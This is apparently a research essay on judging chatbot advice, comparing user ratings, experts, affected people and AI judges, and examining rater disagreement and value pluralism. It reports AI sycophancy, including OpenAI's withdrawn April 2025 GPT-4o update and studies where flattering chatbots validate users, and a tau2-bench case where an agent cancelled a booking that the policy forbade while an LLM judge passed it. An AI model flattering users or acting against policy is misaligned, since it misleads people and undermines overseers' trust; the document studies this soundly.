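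Hewitt and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence on what happens without the briefing and the expert sessions. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six chatbots for about ten minutes, either about proposals from four earlier deliberative polls or, in the control group, about travel. Average opinion changes after the policy conversations were positively associated with those in the original polls, and the control group showed no such pattern. So people can move in broadly similar directions without meeting the experts. This doesn't show that the experts had no influence on the polls, because the chatbots had probably learned from much of the same expert writing and so may have given participants another expert briefing.

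The same study suggests that meeting other people has a separate effect. In the polls, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings narrowed by 0.31 points, but after the chatbot conversations it was almost unchanged (+0.03). The chatbots did reproduce some of the shift in average opinion. Talking to people on the other side is a more likely cause of the narrower gap in the polls than the briefing alone.

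The South Korean poll surveyed its panel before providing any information, after the presentations and study materials, and after three days of discussion, which helps separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion. If a panel moves towards the experts mostly between the first two surveys, the briefing is probably the reason. However, the surveys do not measure what the discussion would have achieved without the briefing, or with a different one.

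Randomly assigning briefings would answer that more directly. Suppose 400 people in 20 panels choose between the two replies to the daughter, and half initially prefer Reply B, the early move. Ten panels read a briefing by geriatricians and ten read one by an organisation of people with dementia. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second end up preferring Reply B, the briefing has largely decided the outcome, and the first group's agreement with geriatricians should count for very little. If the figures are 70% and 66%, both groups have moved in the same direction despite reading different briefings, and their agreement with the geriatricians should count for much more.

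One panel per briefing would not be enough, because people who have discussed a question together tend to give similar answers. If *m* is the size of a panel and ρ is the correlation between its members' answers, the number of independent opinions is smaller than the number of people by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With panels of 20 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 200 people who read each briefing provide about as much information as 69 independent people. Chance alone could then produce a gap of up to about 17 points between the two briefings. The 30-point gap would be clear evidence of influence, but the 4-point gap would not show that the briefing had no effect. Ruling out a small effect would take many more panels, which is one reason to run them online, as Stanford does.

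Researchers could also let half of the panels question experts and have the other half only read about the issue. The experts would write down their own verdicts beforehand, so that researchers could check whether the panels that met them moved closer to those verdicts than the other panels did. If a panel questioned geriatricians who had chosen Reply B and still preferred Reply A, its verdict would be harder to explain by their influence.

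Both kinds of experiment miss anything that every briefing leaves out. To look for this, researchers could deliberately omit a consideration and see whether panels raise it. It would have to be something ordinary people might think of, not a fact like the rate of falls among people with dementia. Suppose the daughter had promised her father that he could stay in his house, and the promise appears in her message but not in the briefing. If most panels raised it themselves and weighed it against the risk of a fall, that part of their verdict would not have come from the experts. If they discussed only the considerations in the briefing, their agreement with the experts who wrote it would be much less informative.

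## Evidence from users and other people affected

The father knows about the promise his daughter made him without being briefed. But a chatbot company normally hears only from its *users*, the people who read the replies, such as the daughter. Her father and the neighbour who checks on him every evening are *affected people*, who bear the consequences of a reply they may never see.

Users also judge a reply both when they receive it, by clicking a thumb or choosing between two replies, and later, after acting on the advice. Companies mostly collect immediate judgments because they are cheap and plentiful. The human study in *RLHS* (2025) compared the two kinds. People used two chatbots in a marketplace setting, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback that took simulated later outcomes into account. The researchers expected satisfaction with the first chatbot to drop once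 people learned how things had turned out. Buyers soon discover a bad purchase, but the daughter may wait a year to see how her father settles, and she will never see what would have happened had she followed the other reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct and whether users like them, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery.

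Before the launch, the company had three kinds of evidence:

- Its automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare the results, the users seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery.

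OpenAI sided with the users and launched, which it later described as "the wrong call". The two favourable results were weaker than they looked. The automated tests did not measure flattery, and the A/B tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, which were also part of the reward the model was trained on. Agreement between the two results was therefore closer to repeating one method than to agreement between two methods. The testers' unease was the only evidence from a different kind of judgment, and it was vague.

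User feedback also helped end the update. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The account does not explain why users' reactions after the launch differed from those in the A/B tests. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement, which suggests that time mattered. In it, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

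OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also added tests for flattery, planned an optional early phase in which users could give direct feedback, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight.

The case shows that experts can notice a fault that user ratings miss, but not how often they do. Companies write public accounts when a launch goes wrong, but seldom when testers feel uneasy and nothing happens. These experts were also designers who knew the company's rules for its models well, so they could sense a departure from those rules without necessarily knowing what a distressed user needs.

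### Flattery and the verdicts of outsiders

Controlled studies can directly compare users' ratings with other people's judgment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* tested eleven language models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was in the wrong. It used 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the writer. The models cleared the writer in 51% of these cases on average.

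The sample contained no posts in which readers had sided with the writer, and a coin toss would also have cleared about half of the writers. The figure therefore shows that the models disagreed with the crowd, but not that they favour whoever is asking. Better evidence for that comes from about 3,000 general requests for advice, where the models explicitly approved of the person's actions 47% more often than human advisers did.

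Two experiments then measured the effect on people. In the first, 804 participants imagined they had written a post whose top comment blamed them, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference between ratings after the approving chatbot and ratings after the disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

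| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Would use the chatbot again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

In the imagined conflicts, participants rated the reply that contradicted the readers' verdict higher, so users and outsiders ranked the replies in opposite orders. No outsiders judged the conflicts from participants' own lives, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous ones, so some of those participants may have been right to feel more certain.

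In the second experiment, the researchers also told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The table therefore compares approval with condemnation, and the condemnation may account for part of each difference.

An exploratory analysis found that the approving replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and said less about that person's point of view. If a chatbot reassures the daughter in the same way, it will tend to leave out her father, and she may not notice the omission. Participants described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one.

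### Flattery and a neutral assistant

A later project, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral assistant as its main comparison. It assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable choices someone had made or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. In session after session, people with the flattering assistant found their conversations more helpful and felt better understood than people with the neutral one.

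Their lives outside the conversations did not improve in the same way. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group (0.2 standard deviations lower). They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did and felt no better understood by them. The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so it needs a second study. Still, a company that looked only at ratings after each session would have seen only positive results.

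In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This suggests that some of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the disapproving chatbot making people reconsider. However, the experiments measured different outcomes, and someone can blame the other person no more than before and still feel less need to apologise.

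Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that users do not always reward flattery. In their study, 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to one of two chatbots. The ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The other had an extra instruction to make people feel confident in their leaning.

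The ordinary chatbot nevertheless moved people away from their leanings. Participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. On questions with a right answer, it reduced their errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The likely reason is that even a flattering adviser mentions things people had overlooked. Making the chatbot more flattering cancelled most of the movement. Users rated the more flattering chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on a five-point scale. It also left them more certain of their choices, although it seems to have reduced their errors less.

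Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict what would happen, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they were leaning. The share was similar among economists and computer scientists, and among junior and senior researchers. Experts from different fields thus agreed on a prediction that was wrong for these tasks.

The studies are consistent with each other if people prefer approval to condemnation or strict neutrality but don't want more approval than chatbots already give. The subject probably matters too. Few people's self-respect depends on a share-price forecast, but a woman who asks whether it is acceptable to move her father against his will may badly want to hear that she is a good daughter. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that flattery could do more harm where a decision touches someone's identity. A high rating is weaker evidence of good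 advice on such questions.

### Asking users about something more specific

Part of the problem may be that a question like "How good was this reply?" leaves users to decide whether to rate comfort, accuracy or usefulness. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants asked about flattery rated a highly flattering chatbot 2.32 standard deviations above a less flattering one. They noticed its uncritical agreement (2.17) much more than its excitement (0.46). The researchers had built the chatbots to differ, so flattery in an ordinary product would be harder to spot. But users can apparently report flattery even when their quality ratings reward it.

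Users who notice a chatbot's flattery do not always object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected what ChatGPT users wrote about flattery. Some complained that praise became meaningless once the chatbot would validate any position, and some worried that it encouraged people to cut off relationships. Others, including one who wrote as a mental health professional, valued the flattery as a source of support.

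In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire on whether a system shares the user's values. With help from experts and about 600 participants, they reduced 1,429 questions from earlier research to 13 statements. Eight concern *value understanding*, for example that the system "can put itself in my shoes". The other five concern *value manifestation*, meaning whether the system's actions reflect what the user wants. Agreeing that it "led me away from what I wanted", for example, counts against the system.

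The researchers then tested discriminant validity with 225 people, who also answered questionnaires on trust in automation, on how creepy they found the technology and on their liking for technology in general. They compared the questionnaires with a ratio:

HTMT = (average correlation between questions from different scales) / √(average correlation within scale A × average correlation within scale B)

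If questions within the two scales correlate at 0.64 and 0.49 on average, and questions from different scales at 0.42, the ratio is 0.42 / √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.75. A ratio near 1 means the two scales barely differ, and Hegemann and colleagues used 0.85 as a strict limit.

Both parts of the scale were clearly separate from a liking for technology, with ratios of 0.15 and 0.19, but they were much closer to trust. The ratio between value manifestation and belief in a system's reliability and competence was 0.76, below the limit but high for two concepts that are supposed to differ.

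Participants saw a self-driving car turn left either carefully or riskily, or a travel assistant plan a budget trip either to London in England or, by mistake, to London in Ontario. The scale detected both faults, with differences in value manifestation of 0.81 and 0.96 standard deviations, but users could have attributed either fault to incompetence. The study lacked the test that would best separate a mismatch in values from incompetence, in which a competent assistant pursues something the user does not want, such as booking the cheapest care home for a parent when the user cares most about the garden.

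The wording also casts doubt on the division into two parts, because all five manifestation statements are complaints and all eight understanding statements are praise. Method variance from people who tend to agree with whatever they read, or who dislike complaining, would make the two groups look like separate qualities.

Participants watched videos or read chats but did not use the systems themselves. All were English speakers from the United States or Britain. Hegemann and colleagues did not have anyone answer twice, because they regard perceived alignment as changing with each interaction. They also did not compare participants' scores with anyone else's judgment. The scale therefore measures whether people feel that a system shares their values, and how often they are right remains unknown.

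Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers could test the scale as a training signal, but warn that a system trained on it might learn only to appear understanding. The warning seems justified, since people say that a flattering assistant understands them best. Researchers could check this by giving the scale to users of flattering, neutral and challenging assistants. If the flattering one scored highest on value understanding, training on the scale would risk repeating the mistake of April 2025.

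### Raters from the groups concerned

Some replies mainly affect people outside the conversation, such as the group a joke is about. Researchers can then ask raters from that group. In 2022, Nitesh Goyal and colleagues gave the same online comments to three pools of American raters, who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, or as neither. Many of the comments mentioned these groups, and the raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to how toxic they found those comments.

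Two datasets later extended such comparisons to chatbots. DICES (2023) collected dozens of safety ratings for each conversation from raters in the United States and India, and recorded the raters' backgrounds. PRISM (2024) collected ratings of replies from 21 language models, given by 1,500 people from 75 countries who had talked to them. Both kept individual ratings, so researchers could see disagreements that a majority vote would have hidden.

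A majority vote can hide the objections of the group a reply describes. In a hypothetical pool, 10% of raters belong to that group. Of these, 60% find the reply demeaning, compared with 10% of the other raters, so the share across the whole pool is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 15%. A majority vote of three raters drawn at random from the pool would reject the reply about 6% of the time, compared with about 65% for three raters from the group. Adding more raters from the general pool would make acceptance even more likely.

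Belonging to a group, however, is only a rough substitute for being affected. Forty percent of the group in this example saw nothing wrong with the reply, and those who objected may not be the people it would hurt. A study should therefore report agreement within the group as well as the gap between groups. If members disagree with one another about as much as with outsiders, group identity explains little of the difference.

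### How patients and the public value illness

Health economists have studied this kind of gap for decades. To compare treatments, they give each state of health a value, with 1 for full health and 0 for death. One method is the *time trade-off*. If someone finds ten years on kidney dialysis as good as four years in full health, dialysis gets a value of 0.4. Researchers can ask patients or members of the public, who have to imagine the illness.

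Patients often value life with their condition more highly than the public does. In a 2003 commentary, Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson cited figures for dialysis of 0.39 from the public and 0.56 from patients. A 2006 review that pooled many studies found no significant difference, and a similar review from 2010 found that patients' values were higher on average, though by much less than in the dialysis example. In some studies of depression, however, patients rated it as worse than the public did, perhaps because people do not get used to depression as they do to many physical conditions.

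Ubel and colleagues discussed several explanations. Healthy people may underestimate how far patients adapt, or think only about what illness takes away and forget the parts of life it doesn't affect. A short description of an illness may mean different things to the two groups. Patients may also use the scale differently, so that "good" means good for someone in their condition.

In an experiment that supports the first explanation, dialysis patients and healthy people recorded their moods on handheld devices for a week. The two groups' moods were similar, though the healthy people had expected the patients' moods to be considerably worse. But people who have had the same condition can also disagree about how bad it is. In another study, people whose colostomies had been reversed gave life with a colostomy a lower value than people who still had one did. Either the former patients remembered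 it as worse than it was, or the current patients had come to terms with a condition they would still rather not have.

The choice of judge changes which treatments look worthwhile. The public values a year of life on dialysis at 0.39 of a year in full health, while patients value it at 0.56. For each year a patient would otherwise have spent on dialysis, a transplant that restores full health therefore gains 0.61 by the public's figure but only 0.44 by the patients' figure. Compared with the public's values, patients' values favour treatments that keep patients alive on dialysis over treatments that would cure them.

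Official bodies differ on whose values to use. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for England's health service, has patients describe their own health on a questionnaire and uses the general public's preferences to value the descriptions. The usual argument is that the public pays for the service and anyone may come to need it. Sweden's agency for subsidising medicines has preferred values from people who have the condition, because they know what it is like. Neither policy is based on a finding that one group is more accurate, and whether affected people have a right to decide is a separate question.

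On the care-home question, the people in the patients' position are those who have already moved into a home, not the daughter or her father. If residents with dementia rate their lives higher than people still living at home expect, the father may be overestimating how unhappy he would be, which favours Reply B. But the residents may also have lowered their expectations. The English arrangement suggests a way to use both kinds of knowledge. Residents could describe their days in detail, and people with early dementia who still live at home could say how they would value such a life.

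## Reading disagreement: error, different questions, or no single answer

The gap between patients' and the public's valuations of dialysis does not show that either group is wrong, and the same is true when two stand-ins disagree about a chatbot's reply. Such a disagreement has four main explanations, and each predicts a different result when a researcher investigates further:

- Random error: some judges were careless or undecided. The gap between the groups shrinks as the researcher adds raters.
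- Bias: something in the judges' position pushes their verdicts one way. The gap remains, and its direction is predictable from that position.
- Different constructs: the groups answered different questions. They agree once the researcher splits the question and puts each part to everyone.
- *Rating indeterminacy*: the case has more than one defensible rating. Disagreement persists among well-informed judges of the same kind who answer the same question.

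Suppose 20 family carers and 20 ethicists choose between the two replies to the daughter. Thirteen carers and eight ethicists prefer Reply B (the early move), a gap of 25 percentage points.

### Random error and bias

Even if carers and ethicists in general held the same opinion, chance could produce a gap of up to about 31 points between two groups of 20. Between two groups of 200, it would rarely produce a gap of more than 10. So if the researcher recruits 200 of each and the gap is still 25 points, chance does not explain it. Asking the same people again a month later would also show whose views were unsettled.

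Adding raters makes a group's average more stable, but it doesn't make the individuals agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. After practising together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, which measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies, was 0.27 for a single psychiatrist. That is well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum.

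If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*)

This gives 0.53 for three psychiatrists, as the researchers report, and would give 0.88 for 20. An average of 20 would therefore be a stable estimate of what psychiatrists think on average, even if any two of them disagreed as much as before. More ratings also do not always reveal a consensus. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as they collected more ratings, and that noise alone could not explain it.

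Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness. Rater A, the most lenient, scored higher than Rater C, the strictest, in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. A researcher can correct for strictness if a rater is equally strict with every reply. *STABLEVAL* (2026), for example, estimates each rater's strictness separately from how ambiguous each item is.

Bias is harder to correct when it favours particular answers. In the care-home example, the tired carers predictably lean towards the early move and the ethicists towards respecting a refusal. One test would compare people caring for a parent now with people who cared for an equally ill parent years ago. If the current carers choose Reply B much more often, their exhaustion probably affects the choice, although former carers may also have forgotten how hard caring was.

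Even then, the influence is not necessarily an error. A tired carer may understand better than anyone else how hard home care will be for the daughter. Her exhaustion distorts her verdict if it merely makes Reply B pleasant to read, but not if it helps her notice a real reason for the move. The researcher would have to ask for her reasons and check whether they apply to this family.

### Different questions under one label

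The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning whether a reply makes clear what a chatbot can't do. Rater C gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, Rater C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Rater A required only that a reply not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help.

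Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values, but the interviews suggest that the two psychiatrists were partly answering different questions: whether a reply states its limits and whether it stays within them. They would probably agree on each, since both can be checked in the text. They might still disagree about whether a chatbot must state its limits, which would be a narrower dispute about values. The researchers did not test this by asking the two questions separately.

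They also overstate what their statistics show. They interpret a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20 for boundaries as one rater scoring high where others scored low, but a constant difference in strictness can also produce a negative alpha. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although neither had distinguished between the replies.

The researchers' description of Rater C as consistently demanding is also uncertain. The scoring guide makes 5 the best score for every quality, but they take Rater C's high harm scores to mean that this psychiatrist saw more danger. If 5 meant the safest, Rater C found the replies safer than the other raters did.

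In the care-home case, the carers may be judging how long the daughter can continue, while the ethicists judge what respect for her father requires. The researcher could ask both groups to rate every reply on both questions. If the groups then agree that Reply B is easier on the daughter and that Reply A respects the father more, they originally disagreed about how much each consideration should count.

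### Four evaluators of a customer-service agent

Automated evaluators can also measure different things under one name. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change the company's database. He ran 2,160 of these conversations and evaluated each in four ways:

- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database with the correct one.
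- A language-model judge read the conversation and passed or failed it.
- The same judge did this with the company's policy in front of it.
- A simple rule checked whether the agent had changed data when it should have, and had left it alone when it should not.

In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the airline's policy did not allow customers to cancel, and the agent cancelled it anyway. The benchmark marked the conversation as a failure and the rule flagged a forbidden change, but the judge passed the conversation because it ended politely.

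When the judge rated the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of conversations. The judge is therefore reliable, but this is little evidence that its verdicts are valid. Im's counts imply that it passed about 96% of all conversations, while the benchmark passed 53%. At those rates, chance alone would produce 53% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.07.

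To find out who was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 conversations for whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing data. The table shows how often each evaluator matched the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations. The last row is for a rule that always answers yes.

| Evaluator | Task (%) | Policy (%) | Decision to change data (%) |
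|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | 81.8 | 65.3 | 75.8 |
| Judge | 58.4 | 67.2 | 57.5 |
| Judge with the policy | 62.2 | 67.1 | 60.0 |
| Rule about changes | 76.6 | 59.5 | 70.8 |
| Always yes | 56.8 | 68.8 | 55.6 |

Im concludes that the evaluators are "separate instruments measuring different properties". That describes the rule well. It caught all 11 forbidden changes in the sample but missed 25 conversations in which the agent was right to make a change but got its content or timing wrong. These misses were predictable because the rule can only detect whether a change happened.

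The description fits the judge less well. If the judge measured a different property, it should match people's labels on that property clearly better than a rule that always says yes, but it did not on any of the three. The judge also passed all 11 forbidden changes, with or without the policy. Its disagreement with the benchmark therefore looks more like a bias towards passing. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11 without the policy and none with it. With the policy, however, it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged correct on every question.

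The two annotators also agreed unequally on the separate questions, with a kappa of 0.69 for the task, 0.48 for the decision to change data and 0.31 for the policy. The policy figure came after they had met to agree on a definition of compliance and judged the conversations again. Im suggests turning each clause of the policy into a separate condition that someone can check. If the annotators still disagreed about a clause, its wording would probably allow more than one reading. Because one annotator designed the study and the other worked at the same organisation, outsiders might disagree more.

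### Qualities whose parts need not agree

Splitting a question may show that its parts are unrelated. Whether this is a defect depends on how the parts relate to the whole. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two cases. In a *reflective* model, the construct causes the things a researcher observes. Melancholia causes both tiredness and a depressed mood, for example, so the two should correlate. In a *formative* model, the parts make up the construct. Life stress, an example Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox discussed in 1991, consists of events such as losing a job, a divorce and a death in the family. There is no reason to expect people who lose a job to have also had a death in the family.

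The Apgar score for newborns works similarly. A doctor or midwife gives the baby 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and adds them up. Some of these signs tend to go together, but the score doesn't depend on that. A baby with bluish hands may have a strong heartbeat, and a weak correlation between skin colour and heart rate would be no reason to leave out skin colour.

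The panel of measurement specialists behind *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* agreed that internal consistency, a measure of how closely a scale's items go together, is irrelevant for formative scales. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* explains that researchers should instead check whether the parts cover the whole construct and how the result changes if they leave one out.

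The quality of advice is plausibly formative, meaning that it is made up of separate parts. A reply to the daughter should keep her father safe, respect his wishes and ask no more of her than she can give. A geriatrician may be the best judge of safety, the father of his wishes and the daughter of what she can manage. If their ratings don't correlate, they may each be measuring a different part well, and treating them as three measures of one trait in a multitrait-multimethod matrix would wrongly suggest poor convergent validity. But two geriatricians who rate safety are measuring the same part, so low agreement between them would still be a defect.

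A formative score also needs weights, which can't be derived from the correlations. Suppose Reply A scores 5 for safety and 9 for respect, while Reply B scores 8 and 4. With equal weights, A wins by 7 to 6. If safety counts twice as much as respect, B wins by about 6.7 to 6.3. Avila and colleagues report that the dispute over whether to use patients' or the public's values extends to these weights. For the daughter's question, choosing the weights is most of the value question, so judges could agree on every component score and still disagree about which reply is better.

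A single total can also hide important differences. A reply that scores 10 for safety and 2 for respect has the same average as one that scores 6 for both, but the father would experience them very differently. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, argues that both kinds of model usually go wrong here, because several things, not just one, generally affect people's lives. This is a reason to report the separate scores even when someone also needs a total.

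### Cases with more than one defensible rating

A single rater may find two answers equally reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) traces this indeterminacy to missing context and to vague definitions of qualities such as toxicity. Ordinary rating tasks make it hard to see because raters must choose one answer.

Suppose 100 raters must say whether Reply B respects the father, and 60 say yes. It may be that 60 think only "yes" is defensible and 40 think only "no" is. Or 20 may think only "yes" is defensible, while the other 80 accept both answers and choose at random, which on average adds 40 more yeses. Forty people reject "yes" in the first case, and nobody does in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several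 answers apply, such as choosing "maybe".

How researchers treat disagreement among raters affects which language model looks like the best substitute for them. The usual method combines the raters' choices into one correct answer per item, a gold label, and selects the model that matches it most often. Guerdan and colleagues compared this method with one that uses every answer a rater finds reasonable, testing eight models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and fluency. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small seventh when the models were scored against forced choices. When they were scored by how well they reproduced people's decisions about which comments to filter out, Mistral Small came first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse.

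These results depend on an assumption, because the human raters had been made to choose one answer and were never asked which answers they found reasonable. The researchers simulated the missing judgments by assuming how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They varied this rate over the range they had measured in the language models, which for fluency was 0.10 to 0.53. Up to a rate of about 0.2 or 0.3, the best method based on forced choices selected a judge nearly as good as the one their own method selected. The study therefore shows that a ranking of AI judges can depend on how often raters would accept both answers, which researchers seldom measure, but it does not show that Mistral Small matched people best.

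Measuring it need not require many extra ratings. In the simulations, asking for both kinds of answer on a sample of 100 was almost as good as asking for both throughout. In the care-home case, the researcher could let raters mark either reply or both as defensible. If 15 of the 20 carers and 15 of the 20 ethicists mark both, most of the 25-point gap may come from how the two groups break ties.

A rater may also mark both because the case is difficult and she doesn't know which reply is better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that language models disagree with people mainly on texts that also divide people, and attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. But people also disagree about questions that are clear but hard. To tell these cases apart, the researcher can ask what information would settle the matter and then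 supply it. Good figures on falls should bring the ethicists closer together if they disagree about the father's risk, but not if they disagree about which of his wishes should count.

Disagreement among the three psychiatrists is some evidence that there is no single answer, since they shared a profession, a scoring guide and a training session, and each could explain a consistent approach. But Jafari and colleagues chose them to differ in speciality and outlook, and three people are too few to show how common each approach is. The researchers also did not ask the psychiatrists to read one another's reasons and score the replies again, which would have tested whether they still disagreed after discussion.

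### What agreement means if there is, or is not, a right answer

Well-informed ethicists may still disagree about the two replies after the researcher has ruled out noise and bias and everyone has answered the same question. How to interpret their disagreement depends on what makes an answer to a value question right.

One possibility is that there is a fact about which reply is better, and that judges estimate it as radiologists estimate whether a patient is ill. The best argument for this view is how people regard their own past views. Someone who used to think that a husband should decide where his wife lives, and no longer does, thinks she was wrong, not that her taste has changed. If she is right, there was something to be wrong about, and lasting disagreement shows only that such questions are hard. Agreement among experts, citizens, users and AI-assisted raters is then evidence of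 accuracy, provided that their errors are largely independent. Their rate of agreement can also be used to calculate a range for their accuracy, because that calculation assumes one right answer.

Others hold that the right answer to some questions is whatever a fair procedure produces. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gives gambling as an example. If the bets are fair and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of money is fair, because there is no other standard to judge it by. A criminal trial is different, since the defendant is guilty or not whatever the jury decides. The argument is most persuasive for public rules, such as general rules for how chatbots should advise families. It's hard to say what would make such a rule correct besides acceptance by informed people after a fair discussion.

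On this view, a deliberating panel can settle the answer instead of estimating it, so disagreement from experts does not show that the panel was wrong. Agreement between panels still matters, because if two equally fair panels adopt opposite rules, the procedure has not determined an answer. If the standard is instead what people would conclude in an ideal discussion, a real panel can only estimate the answer, and problems with its briefing or sample can again make that estimate wrong.

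Value pluralists believe that reasonable values can conflict with no common scale for weighing them. Joseph Raz describes a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). If Replies A and B were equally good, then a slightly improved version of A, with a second day each week at the day centre, would be better than B. Many people who have thought hard about the choice would still not judge it better. This suggests that neither original reply was better and that they were not equal. But the test can't rule out that these people just don't know how the replies compare.

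If the pluralists are right, the division among the ethicists is a finding, and a majority vote would discard it. Convergence then shows where values do not conflict, as when all the groups reject a reply that encourages a man to spend his father's savings on a holiday. Unanimity on the choice between A and B would be surprising, and if it occurred, the researcher should check whether all the judges came from similar backgrounds.

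A final position is that experts' agreement doesn't entitle them to decide. An adult who understands his situation can refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends, even if the surgeons are right about his chances. Likewise, if the father can still make this decision, the geriatricians' agreement can inform his choice but not override it. His right to stay at home, however, doesn't oblige his daughter to look after him there.

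The authority view is compatible with any of the others, because someone can be entitled to make a choice that is worse for him. It gives little support to training on user ratings, because the daughter's right to make her own decisions doesn't make her ratings accurate, and a model trained on them also advises other families. Convergence matters here mainly when one person speaks for another. The daughter represents her father better if her account of his wishes matches his own, but Harrison Dening and colleagues found that relatives' predictions often did not match what the person said.

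### What alignment researchers assume about values

Most alignment research comes closest to the view that quality is a single quantity that judges estimate. Of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed, 90% treated values as measurable and 87% used utility maximisation, which means training a system to get the highest score on one scale. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% did not say which people's values they meant. Of the papers that used human raters, 77% did not state how many, so readers cannot judge how much random error the ratings contain.

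Smart and colleagues argue that this approach commits researchers to a theory in which values are individual, stable and reducible to one scale. A reward model does use one scale. It gives each reply a single number, so it must rank an answer that protects the father above or below one that respects his refusal, or treat them as equal. But researchers can use such a model for convenience without believing that values work that way. The developers of one early system trained on human ratings wrote that it followed the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than human values in general.

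The sample may also make preferences look more dominant than they are. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, three of them about training on human preferences, and selected from the papers that cited those four. Work on alignment that starts from moral principles or law was less likely to appear.

The reviewers' own disagreement shows how hard such labels are to interpret. Two annotators read each paper, and they agreed on whether it assumed one basic value or several in only 54% of cases, with a mean kappa of 0.22. On whether it treated values as fixed or changing, agreement was 51% and kappa 0.13. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that they may have applied different criteria and do not regard themselves as interchangeable raters. A paper may say that people hold many values and then score every reply on one scale, so one annotator could classify it by what it says and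 another by its method. Asking about the two separately would show how much of the disagreement arose because one question covered both.

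## Inferring from cases people can judge to cases nobody can

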